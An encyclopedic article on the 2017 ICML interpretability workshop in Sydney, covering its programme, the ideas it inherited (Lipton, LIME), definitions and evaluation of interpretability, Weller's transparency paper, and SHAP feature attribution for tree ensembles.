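# The 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI 2017)

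## The workshop, its programme and how it differed from 2016

The 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI 2017) was a one-day research meeting in Sydney on 10 August 2017. It covered how people can understand what a machine-learning model does, or why. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is one of the field's main annual gatherings.

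An ICML workshop is a smaller meeting alongside the main conference, with its own organisers, theme and speakers. The workshop book from ICML (2017) lists eleven workshops for 10 August alone, on subjects from self-driving cars to video games. Workshop papers are short and often describe early work, so they are best read as ideas with a first test. In its call for papers the following year, WHI invited works in progress, position papers and accounts of open problems as well as finished research, including work that had recently appeared elsewhere.

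On the page for ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the organisers argued that the workshop was needed because models learned by algorithms from historical data increasingly support people's decisions, such as which treatments doctors choose, what prison sentences judges give and which companies executives buy. The trend was towards very complex models, which often predicted best but whose "black-box nature offers little comfort to decision makers". The organisers concluded that the field needed models that were both interpretable and highly accurate, so that people would adopt them, trust them and use them safely. This assumes that a user who feels more comfortable with a model is also safer with it, but comfort and safety do not always go together, as a paper at the previous year's workshop had already pointed out.

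### The basic terms

A hospital might want to predict which pneumonia patients are in most danger. Its records show past patients' age and blood pressure, whether they had asthma, and whether they survived. Each item used to make the prediction is called a feature. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a classifier, a model that sorts new cases into classes, here "high risk" and "low risk".

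The classifier might be a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the patient is over 65 and, if so, whether their blood pressure is low. A nurse could work through it by hand, which makes it a directly readable model. Predictions often improve if the algorithm grows a thousand different trees and combines their answers, forming a tree ensemble. Each tree is still readable, but nobody can keep a thousand in mind. The ensemble is therefore a black-box model, meaning that hospital staff can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow what happens in between. Deep neural networks, which pass the features through many layers of arithmetic, present the same difficulty.

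The hospital could go back to the single tree and perhaps lose some accuracy. Or it could keep the ensemble and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour produced after training. An example is "for this patient, age raised the risk most, and blood pressure hardly mattered". Adding the explanation doesn't change the model, so the ensemble stays as accurate as before. But because the explanation is separate from the model, it can describe the model's behaviour incorrectly.

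### The day in Sydney

ICML lists Kush Varshney, Adrian Weller, Been Kim and Dmitry Malioutov as the organisers. Kim also gave a tutorial on interpretable machine learning at the same conference, according to a biography from Stanford Law School. The nine accepted papers each had a fifteen-minute talk slot, and three invited speakers had longer ones.

The day began at 8.30 with "A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures", by Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues. The paper defines interpretability relative to the recipient of the explanation, which need not be a human. Two papers on explaining trained models followed. "Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets" looks for features that a classifier uses in combination, and "Consistent Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles" divides the credit for a prediction among the features. David Sontag, an MIT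 professor who taught machine learning for healthcare, then gave the first invited talk. ICML's entry for the talk, *Invited Talk* (2017), has no title or abstract, so its subject is unknown.

The session after the morning break began with "Program Induction to Interpret Transition Systems", which describes the behaviour of a changing system as a short computer program. "Interpretable Active Learning" explains why a learning system asks people to label some examples and not others. "e-QRAQ" provides a dataset and a simulated user for training software that asks questions about an ambiguous story and explains its reasoning. Tony Jebara, who spoke about work at Netflix, closed the morning with "Interpretability Through Causality", a talk on models designed to capture causes as well as correlations.

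Two of the three afternoon papers propose models that people can read. The model in "Interpretable Low-Dimensional Regression via Data-Adaptive Smoothing" splits the data into blocks and predicts a single value in each. The one in "General Latent Feature Modeling for Data Exploration Tasks" looks for hidden yes-or-no traits behind data of mixed types. Between these two papers, Pang Wei Koh, whose research traced predictions back to training examples, gave the third invited talk, which also has no published title. The last paper of the day, Weller's "Challenges for Transparency", discusses when openness about a system can do harm.

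The programme allowed five minutes for best-paper awards at four o'clock. The entry in ICML (2017) invites people to the ceremony but names no winners, and none have been found elsewhere. ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Kim and Varshney as panellists for the closing session, with Weller as moderator. Only Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher known for work on kernel methods and causality, had no other part in the printed programme. No recording or transcript has been found, so what the panellists said is not currently known.

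### New York, a year earlier

The Sydney workshop was the second in the series. The first, held in New York on 23 June 2016, had five invited speakers, while Sydney had three. The five were the economist Susan Athey, the psychologist Jacob Feldman, and the machine-learning researchers Rich Caruana, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach (ICML, 2016). The Sydney proceedings contain nine papers, each five to eight pages long (ICML, 2017). Kim, Malioutov and Varshney ran the first workshop, and Weller joined them for the second. On the day of the first, Weller was helping to run a different workshop, on reliable machine learning.

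The organisers listed visual analytics, the use of interactive pictures to explore data and models, as a topic in both years, but none of the nine Sydney papers was devoted to it. The Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning, held the same day, also took such work and included a paper co-written by Kim. A visualisation workshop had also run on the same day as WHI in New York (ICML, *All workshops at a glance*, 2016). The "right to explanation", the idea that new European Union rules would entitle people to an explanation of algorithmic decisions that affect them, had also come up in New York, but it was not the main subject of any Sydney paper.

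### Lipton on what the word means

Two papers from New York set out ideas that the Sydney authors inherited. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers kept calling their models interpretable, but few said what the word meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and many of the claims were only quasi-scientific. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined.

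The argument starts from why people ask for interpretations. The usual test of a classifier only compares its predictions with the right answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something this test doesn't measure. They may want confidence that the model will work in new conditions, a clue to causes, information that helps a person decide, or assurance that the decisions are fair.

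Lipton's best example is a model for predicting death from pneumonia, described by Caruana and colleagues. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the records, but this was because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would withdraw the care that had produced the good outcomes. Measuring the model's accuracy on past records would not reveal this problem.

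From motives Lipton turned to properties, and separated understanding how a model works from getting useful information out of it afterwards. Lipton's name for the former is transparency, a narrower use of that word than the common one of making information about a system available to some audience. It has three levels:

- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the model's numbers and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
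- Decomposability: each input, number and step has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will always arrive at a single solution.

A model can have one of these and lack another. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and mathematicians understand its training very well. But nobody can simulate one with thousands of features, and elaborately hand-engineered features mean nothing to a reader. The weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is therefore true only on some definitions, and Lipton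 asked authors to say which one they meant.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures, accounts of a single prediction, and similar past cases. Lipton observed that if humans count as interpretable, it is only in this sense, because nobody can inspect the brain processes behind a decision. But human explanations can mislead. Admissions officers, for example, have attributed decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the word disguised racial or gender discrimination. Similarly, a developer who tunes explanations until users are satisfied may unintentionally produce ones that are plausible but false. Lipton therefore wanted anyone offering a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and show evidence that it serves that purpose.

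The paper has no experiments, and it does not say which kind of interpretability matters most. Its argument rests on counterexamples that make it hard to defend calling a whole class of models interpretable. These also reached an audience beyond the workshop when Sontag used many of Lipton's slides in *Interpretability of machine learning models*, a lecture for MIT students of healthcare.

### How LIME works

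In the other New York paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) were more hopeful about explaining models after the fact. They argued that developers should choose whichever model predicts best and explain it as a black box. The explanation can then be tailored to its reader. They cited one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050, and no single readable model could suit both. Developers can also replace the model without retraining its users, or compare two very different models using the same kind of explanation.

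Their main example was LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method itself comes from a longer paper by the same team, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME does not try to describe the whole model. It describes how the model behaves close to one input, on the view that even a very complicated function may look simple at short range. For a text classifier the procedure runs as follows:

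1. Describe the document as a list of words, each marked 1 for present. The classifier may work on something much less readable internally, but the explanation will be in words.
2. Make many altered copies of the document by deleting words at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the probability it gives.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with two words missing counts for more than one with fifty missing.
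5. Choose a small number of words, K, and fit a linear model that uses only those words to predict the black box's outputs.
6. Show the user the K words with their weights. A positive weight means that the word pushed the prediction towards the class in question, and a negative one that it pushed away.

In symbols, let f be the black box, x the original input and g the simple model. Each altered copy has two forms: z, which the black box reads, and z′, the list of ones and zeros which g reads. LIME picks the g that minimises

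L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The first term, L, sums the squared differences between the simple model and the black box, weighting each copy z by πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity; here it is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise. Checking every set of K words would take too long, so the method first selects K words with the lasso, a standard technique for finding sparse models, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a thousand-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from a large image network, where LIME hides patches of the picture rather than words, took about ten minutes.

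The best argument for LIME comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem. In this case, a post-hoc explanation exposed the gap Lipton describes between a test score and what people actually want.

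LIME works less well on the sentence "This is not bad." When Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a neural network's positive classification of that sentence, LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together produce the classification. A linear explanation cannot represent that interaction, so a reader could wrongly conclude that "bad" alone counts as positive for the network.

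The team acknowledged such limits. If the black box is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will describe it faithfully, although LIME can measure and report the misfit. An explanation in terms of image patches cannot account for a model that calls a photograph "retro" because the whole image is sepia. Where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however good the approximation. The team was less concerned about randomness and described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives more weight to copies near the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) challenged this by demonstrating several sources of uncertainty in how LIME builds an explanation. "Interpretable Active Learning" had already extended LIME at the 2017 workshop in Sydney.

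### The later workshops

The series grew after Sydney. The third workshop, in Stockholm on 14 July 2018, had 17 papers in the proceedings from ICML (2018). Several examined explanation methods instead of proposing new ones, including "On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" and "Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity" [sic]. The second discusses what should count as "near" when a simple model stands in for a complicated one, and LIME depends on that choice.

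In 2019 the fourth WHI merged with a workshop on interactive data analysis and did not run under its own name. ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019) records the joint event on 14 June. It kept a session of interpretability talks and added a discussion of a California bill on pretrial release and detention, returning to the 2017 announcement's interest in judges. WHI returned separately for its fifth edition on 17 July 2020, for which ICML lists seven organisers, including Kim, Varshney, Weller and Dhurandhar, whose paper had opened the Sydney programme. There is no sign of a sixth. ICML continued to cover interpretability in 2021, with workshops on explainable AI (ICML, 2021) and interpretable machine learning in healthcare.

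## Defining interpretability and measuring it

### Three levels of evaluation

A few months before the Sydney workshop, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers mostly judged interpretability by the rule "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a kind of model interpretable, such as a short list of rules, and then look for the best model of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such judgements were reasonable up to a point, but these judgements give no way to compare a model that uses five features with one that bases its predictions on five typical cases. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and they call for evidence that a method achieves this.

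On this account, some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have minor consequences or because engineers understand the problem well enough to trust the results. Sorting letters by postcode is one example. Explanations help when the goal given to the system leaves out something that matters. A clinical system designed to lower cholesterol, for instance, may not account for whether patients will keep to the treatment.

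Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the system's help while researchers check whether the explanations lead them to catch more errors. Explanations written by other people serve as a baseline.
- Human-grounded: people, often without special training, do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation).
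- Functionally-grounded: nobody takes part. Researchers score a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. This suits proxies that experiments with people have already validated, and methods that are too immature to try on anyone.

Kim taught this material at ICML that August, using the slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017). The audience followed decision trees by hand and clapped, stomped or raised an arm on reaching the answer. The first tree had three questions and the last more than twenty, so the audience could experience a supposedly readable kind of model becoming unreadable. The slides also rank the three levels of evaluation. Tests with real users cost the most and have the highest validity, while formal proxies cost little but may not meet any real need. Nobody knows, for example, whether a model with five features would save more patients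 than one with ten.

Experiments at the middle level can show which proxies deserve attention. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, including Kim and Doshi-Velez, asked people to check whether a recommended meal or medicine followed from a set of rules. The meals and medicines were for aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. A proxy that only counts terms would not capture this difference. The Sydney paper by Tansey and colleagues also included a study with people.

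### Interpretability as improvement in a receiver

*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), which opened the Sydney programme, defined interpretability relative to the receiver of the information, which need not be human. This receiver, called the target model, can be a person, a linear model or something with superhuman abilities. The paper borrowed this approach from the theory of computation, which classifies a formal language by the kind of machine needed to recognise it.

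Let M_T be the target model and I the information that a procedure passes to it, and let M_T(I) be the target model after it has used that information. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

e(M_T(I)) ≤ δ · e(M_T)

where e is the expected error on some chosen range of cases. A δ of 0.5 means that the information at least halves the error. The closer δ is to zero, the more interpretable the procedure. The range of cases can be everything the model will meet or only the neighbourhood of one input, so the definition also covers local explanations such as LIME's.

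The one restriction is that the target model must stay in the same class of models. A linear model, for example, can use new weights or a better choice of features, but not information about how two features interact.

A second condition deals with robustness. Suppose researchers have an ordinary test set, T, and an altered one, R, made by adding noise or by deliberately attacking the model. Writing ê for the error measured on each set, they require

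ê_R(M_T(I)) − ê_T(M_T(I)) ≤ γ · (ê_R(M_T) − ê_T(M_T))

Each difference is the extra error that the alteration causes. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2018), the longer version of the paper, gives an example with simulated data. A linear classifier had an error of 23.4%. Information from a more flexible classifier reduced this to 21.8%, so δ is about 0.93. Flipping a tenth of the labels raised the two errors to 29.0% and 27.8%. The extra error was 5.6 points without the information and 6.0 with it, so γ is about 1.07, which means the information made the classifier slightly less robust even though it improved accuracy.

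Dhurandhar and colleagues applied the framework to existing work. Their main example is a study of Taiwanese insurance claims, in which a linear model predicted people's medical costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Its average error was 103.64% of average spending. A selection procedure then added 19 of the 264 finer diagnosis categories used by a more complex model, and the error fell to 95.83%. The ratio of the new error to the old gives δ = 0.925. The improved model also did slightly better than the complex one, whose error was 96.52%.

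In another example, the receiver was an engineer at a chip factory. The team showed the engineer a list of at most four rules learned from measurements of 8,926 wafers, the discs from which chips are cut. The engineer noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers outside specification fell from 20% to 19%. That share is the error, so δ = 0.95.

The 2018 version adds more cases, including a study in which students diagnosed patients using a set of rules:

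| Information | Receiver | Error before | Error after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 diagnosis categories | Linear cost model | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 |
| Up to four rules | Factory engineer | 20% | 19% | 0.95 |
| LIME's choice of features | Sparse linear classifier | 82.6% | 7.9% | 0.1 |
| Rules linking symptoms to diseases | Students | 50% | 3% | 0.06 |

These values of δ are hard to compare. LIME's "before" figure comes from choosing features at random, and the students' is the score expected from guessing, not a measured one. Almost any sensible help looks impressive against such weak baselines. All four cases have γ = 0 because nobody tested robustness, so the zeros are not evidence of it. Without an altered test set, both differences are zero and any γ satisfies the condition.

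### Does any useful hint count?

Under the definition, any information that improves the receiver's performance on the task counts as an interpretation. Dhurandhar and colleagues even allowed the procedure to be an oracle that produces useful information without a complex model behind it. More training data would therefore count, and so would a leaked copy of the test answers if the receiver could use it. They argued that an interpretation has to bear on the task, because otherwise anything would explain anything. That is a good reason to require improvement, but it doesn't show that improvement is enough. The engineer's rules seem like an interpretation because they led a person to find a cause, but δ measures only the improvement. It would have been the same if the engineer had achieved that improvement by turning a dial on instruction.

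The definition can also exclude too much. An explanation that reveals that a bank's model refused a loan because of the applicant's race may be very valuable without improving anyone's predictions. One could reply that the measure of error is open to choice, and the paper suggests human satisfaction or confidence when there is no obvious task. But a false explanation can also raise satisfaction and confidence.

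The medical example also does not fit easily with the rule about staying in the same class. The linear model began with 32 diagnosis variables and ended with 51. If the class contains only linear models with the original 32 variables, the new model is outside it. If the class allows any of the diagnosis variables, it includes models with almost 300, and the rule no longer keeps the receiver simple.

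Dhurandhar and colleagues responded to this objection in 2018. They conceded that the added variables make the model more complex in the standard mathematical sense, but argued that experts could still understand it because the additions did not number in the hundreds. In effect, human judgement now decides what belongs to the class. The workshop version had described the target model as only a benchmark that need not be interpretable. The later version favours simple target models that people can read, so that making one more accurate also helps its reader.

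One of the new experiments shows the benefit. A random forest predicted whether people would find a smell pleasant with an error of 0.24, while a sparse linear model had an error of 0.32. The team retrained the linear model with more weight on examples where the forest was confident, and its error fell to 0.26. Experts recognised its top features as describing the shape and charge of the molecule, and went on to further studies. But the same paper also uses small neural networks, which nobody can read, as target models. The preference for readable receivers is therefore advice about using the definition, which still allows any receiver.

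### Weller on who benefits from transparency

The last paper of the day explained why a satisfied audience is a poor test. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, listed eight types of transparency by their purpose:

1. Developers see how a system works, so that they can debug or improve it.
2. Users get a sense of what it does and why, so that they can predict its behaviour in new situations and trust it.
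3. Society learns its strengths and limits and loses an understandable fear of the unknown.
4. A user learns the reason for one decision, such as a refusal of credit, and can check or challenge it.
5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, traces a decision in detail, for example after a self-driving car crashes.
6. Testers monitor the system against safety standards.
7. Users feel comfortable with a decision and keep using the system.
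8. Users take some action, such as buying a recommended product.

In the last two, the explanations are aimed at users but benefit the deployer, the company that releases the system. Weller thought the other six were broadly good for society, provided that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey how the system reached its output and hide nothing important. Faithfulness is hard to test. If a program highlights the part of a photograph that led a classifier to answer "beagle", a person cannot tell from the picture alone whether the highlighted part should include the dog's legs, because that depends on what the classifier used. Faithfulness is also not always enough, because a deployer can pick the most convenient of many faithful explanations.

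Weller also treated transparency as a means to other ends. People want to understand self-driving cars mainly because they want them to be safe. If a car passes demanding tests and hardly ever crashes, it may be right to allow it on the road before anyone fully understands it. Effort put into explanation might save more lives if it went directly into safety. Transparency can also do harm, since publishing all the code and data behind a parole system would help people game it and could expose private information.

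Weller cited an experiment from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) to show how an empty explanation might soothe users. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a university copying machine. Of those asked, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when it was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information.

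Weller reported only the results for small favours, where the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person. For big favours, 24% of people agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty reason and 42% when given the real one, so the empty reason no longer helped. Each group had only 15 to 25 people, and in a later partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), compliance with this sort of request depended on the kind of reason given. The experiment therefore supports Weller's worry best where little is at stake, such as accepting a film recommendation. A person who has been refused a loan has much more reason to notice that an explanation is empty.

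One of Weller's examples involves no deception. Six cars travel from one town to another, three by each of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where the delay is ten times the number of cars on it, and a long stretch, where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. Each car's total delay is 10·3 + (50 + 3) = 83.

Now the drivers learn of a hidden road that links the two narrow stretches and avoids both long ones. Its delay is 10 plus the number of cars on it. The first driver to try it would take 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, so switching saves time. Others follow until nobody can gain by changing, with two cars on each old route and two on the new one. Both narrow stretches then carry four cars. The old routes take 40 + 52 = 92 and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92, so everyone's trip takes longer than before.

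This is Braess's paradox. The information is true and each driver uses it sensibly, but each also slows the others down. The example proves that true information can hurt everyone who receives it, but doesn't show how often this happens. The harm also depends on who is told, because a traffic controller who knew about the road could keep it closed.

In another example, Hammond and Axelrod simulated agents from four tribes that could cooperate with or cheat each other. Successful strategies spread, and after many rounds almost every agent cooperated with its own tribe and cheated the rest. Weller concluded that making ethnicity visible had led to discrimination. This follows partly from the set-up, because agents that cannot see tribes cannot discriminate by tribe, but the simulation also showed that discrimination, once possible, tended to win across a wide range of settings. The result may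 not hold for people, who have laws and can change their minds. It gives some support to the common practice of removing race or gender from a model's data, although a model can often infer them from other features.

### Must the receiver be human?

Weller suggested measuring an explanation by how much agent B improves at a task after receiving limited information from agent A. His example was telling a chess beginner to "try to control the center" and seeing whether the beginner plays better. This measure is very close to δ-interpretability and has the same advantage of not requiring anyone to measure understanding directly. The limit on information is a useful addition because it makes it harder to pass off a long list of answers as an explanation.

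The two papers differ on whether the recipient must be human. Dhurandhar and colleagues treat explaining something to a person and improving a linear model as cases of one concept. They said this let them test the definition without specifying how much complexity a person can handle. Weller's eight types all have human audiences, and the paper treats machines that help each other understand as a separate subject, "machine interpretability", which might lead to ways to measure human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim include a human recipient in their definition.

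*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later used both kinds of receiver, machine and human, to test chess concepts. It extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play at a superhuman level, and kept those that could be taught to another AI agent. It then tested them by teaching them to four of the world's top grandmasters, who all improved on their earlier performance.

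### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Tests with people remain rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a human study in only 128, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because the search for human studies covered only papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey it cites, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five had tested with users. Quality was also a problem, as many of the studies simply asked people whether they thought something was explainable.

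Simulation is now a common test, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces it to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Forward simulation still means what it did in 2017. Counterfactual simulation then meant finding a change to the input that would produce a given output, but now usually means predicting what the model will do after a given change. In both forms, the receiver has to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, which differs from the test in most of Dhurandhar and colleagues' examples. A faithful account of a bad model can therefore score well on simulation without making anyone better at the underlying task.

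The receiver of an explanation is often a second model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two copies of a model to imitate the original, one with explanations and one without. The score is the first copy's accuracy minus the second's. The before-and-after comparison from 2017 is similar but uses a ratio instead of a difference.

Large language models can also serve as the receiver without special training, but they may ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Given only the task and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers had chosen test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always predicting the correct label would score only 0.5. The language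 models were apparently doing the task themselves and happened to share many of the classifier's mistakes.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this but creates another loophole. An "explanation" that revealed which label meant "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier worked, beat every real method tested. The δ definition also fails to exclude this kind of leak. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a leak as a baseline in every test that hides the names.

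*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) suggests that how much an explanation helps a language model is also a poor guide to how much it helps a person. In the study, 28 people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered question. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, which is the pattern Weller feared. Across a wider set of explanations, a weaker language model improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

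That objection is no longer convincing when the receiver is meant to be a machine, such as an automated auditor. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) tested whether three tools that read a language model's internal activity help an AI agent predict the model's behaviour. They first collected odd behaviours and identified their causes by experiment. One model, for example, misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent then had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

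None of the tools made the agent more accurate than it was when it read the conversation alone, and this held for agents built on models from three companies. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide some behaviour and an agent had to uncover it. One likely reason is that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For the tool that describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

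## Explaining a model after it has been trained

Three of the Sydney papers offer ways to explain a trained model or its training. So does the research that Pang Wei Koh, an invited speaker, and Percy Liang presented at the main conference.

### Dividing the credit among features

Tree ensemble software usually scores each feature's importance. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that a feature's score can fall when a model relies more on that feature. Its example is a pair of small trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough, where all four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

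Tree A splits on fever first. It outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so its average output is 20. Tree B splits on cough first and adds 10 to tree A's output whenever the patient has a cough. It outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise, with an average of 25. Cough therefore matters more in tree B than in tree A.

A "path" method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, fever comes first in tree A and raises the average from 20 to 40, then cough raises it from 40 to 80, so cough scores 40. In tree B, cough comes first and raises the average from 25 to 50, so it scores only 25.

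Using a single order causes the problem. Most of the risk depends on the combination of symptoms, so whichever symptom comes second gets more credit. A SHAP value averages a feature's contribution over every order. In tree A, cough adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 30. In tree B, it adds 25 or 45, so its SHAP value is 35.

Two common ways to score a feature's importance across a whole model have the same fault as the path method. One is gain, the total reduction in squared error from the feature's splits, and the other is the number of times the model splits on the feature.

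| Score | Cough, tree A | Cough, tree B | Fever, tree A | Fever, tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Number of splits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

For a model with M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. f(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in f when i is added to S.

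The formula comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee relied on a proof that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only this one has three properties: the numbers account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when its effect on the model grows. The path method already had the first two. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, a longer version of the paper, noted that one older score also has the third property, consistency. That score measures how much the model's error grows when a feature's values are shuffled, but it describes a whole dataset and cannot explain a single prediction.

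### How Tree SHAP saves time

Using the formula directly takes far too long. With M features there are 2^M sets, or about 10³⁰ when M is 100, and for each set a program must walk through every tree to estimate f(S). At each split, the program follows the patient's branch if the feature is known; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. For T trees with up to L leaves each, the running time grows as O(TL·2^M).

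Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, Tree SHAP, accounts for all the sets in one pass through each tree. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the proportion of sets that would lead to each branch. It counts sets of different sizes separately because the weight in the formula depends on size. At each leaf, it uses these counts to credit the features on the path there. The work at a leaf therefore depends on the depth of the tree, D, not the total number of features, which reduces the running time to O(TLD²). Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds.

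To test the scores, Lundberg and Lee trained 300 trees to predict the cognitive scores of 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study from 200 measures of gene activity. They then grouped participants whose predictions had similar explanations, hoping to find people who were ill for similar reasons. They started with each participant in a separate group, merged the groups one by one, and tracked how much of the variation in cognitive scores the groups still explained. Grouping people by the gene data alone did no better than random grouping. Grouping them by path scores did significantly better, and grouping them by SHAP values did significantly better than using path scores. This is good evidence that SHAP values carry more information about the outcome, but Lundberg and Lee did not test whether the groups correspond to different forms of the disease.

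The 2018 paper added a small study with 34 people recruited online. They saw tree A, learned that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80, and divided the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values. But fever and cough have identical roles in tree A, which makes an equal split easy to reach, so tree B would have been a harder test.

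### Objections to SHAP

The uniqueness proof applies only after someone has decided what a model outputs when a feature is missing. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) described several options: inserting a fixed baseline value, averaging over the feature's values in the whole dataset, or averaging only over cases that match the known features. These options can produce different Shapley values for the same prediction.

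Lundberg and Lee chose the last option, but Tree SHAP only approximates it. Karczmarz and colleagues explained that the guarantee for its tree walk requires independent features. Without independence, the order of the splits can matter again. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 40 have both fever and cough, 40 have neither, and 10 have each symptom alone. A model outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest, so the average is 32. For a patient with both, the output is 48 points above average, and each symptom should get 24 of those points because the two play identical roles. But if the tree splits on fever first, Tree SHAP gives fever 36 and cough 12. If it splits on cough first, the numbers swap. In the fever-first tree, when only the cough is known, the algorithm uses a 50% chance of fever, the rate among all patients, instead of the 80% rate among patients with a cough.

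Lundberg and colleagues' 2020 version of the method can instead fill in missing features from sampled training examples. With the full data, this would give each symptom 24 points in this case. However, this approach needs the training data, and it can combine features from different people into patients who could not exist.

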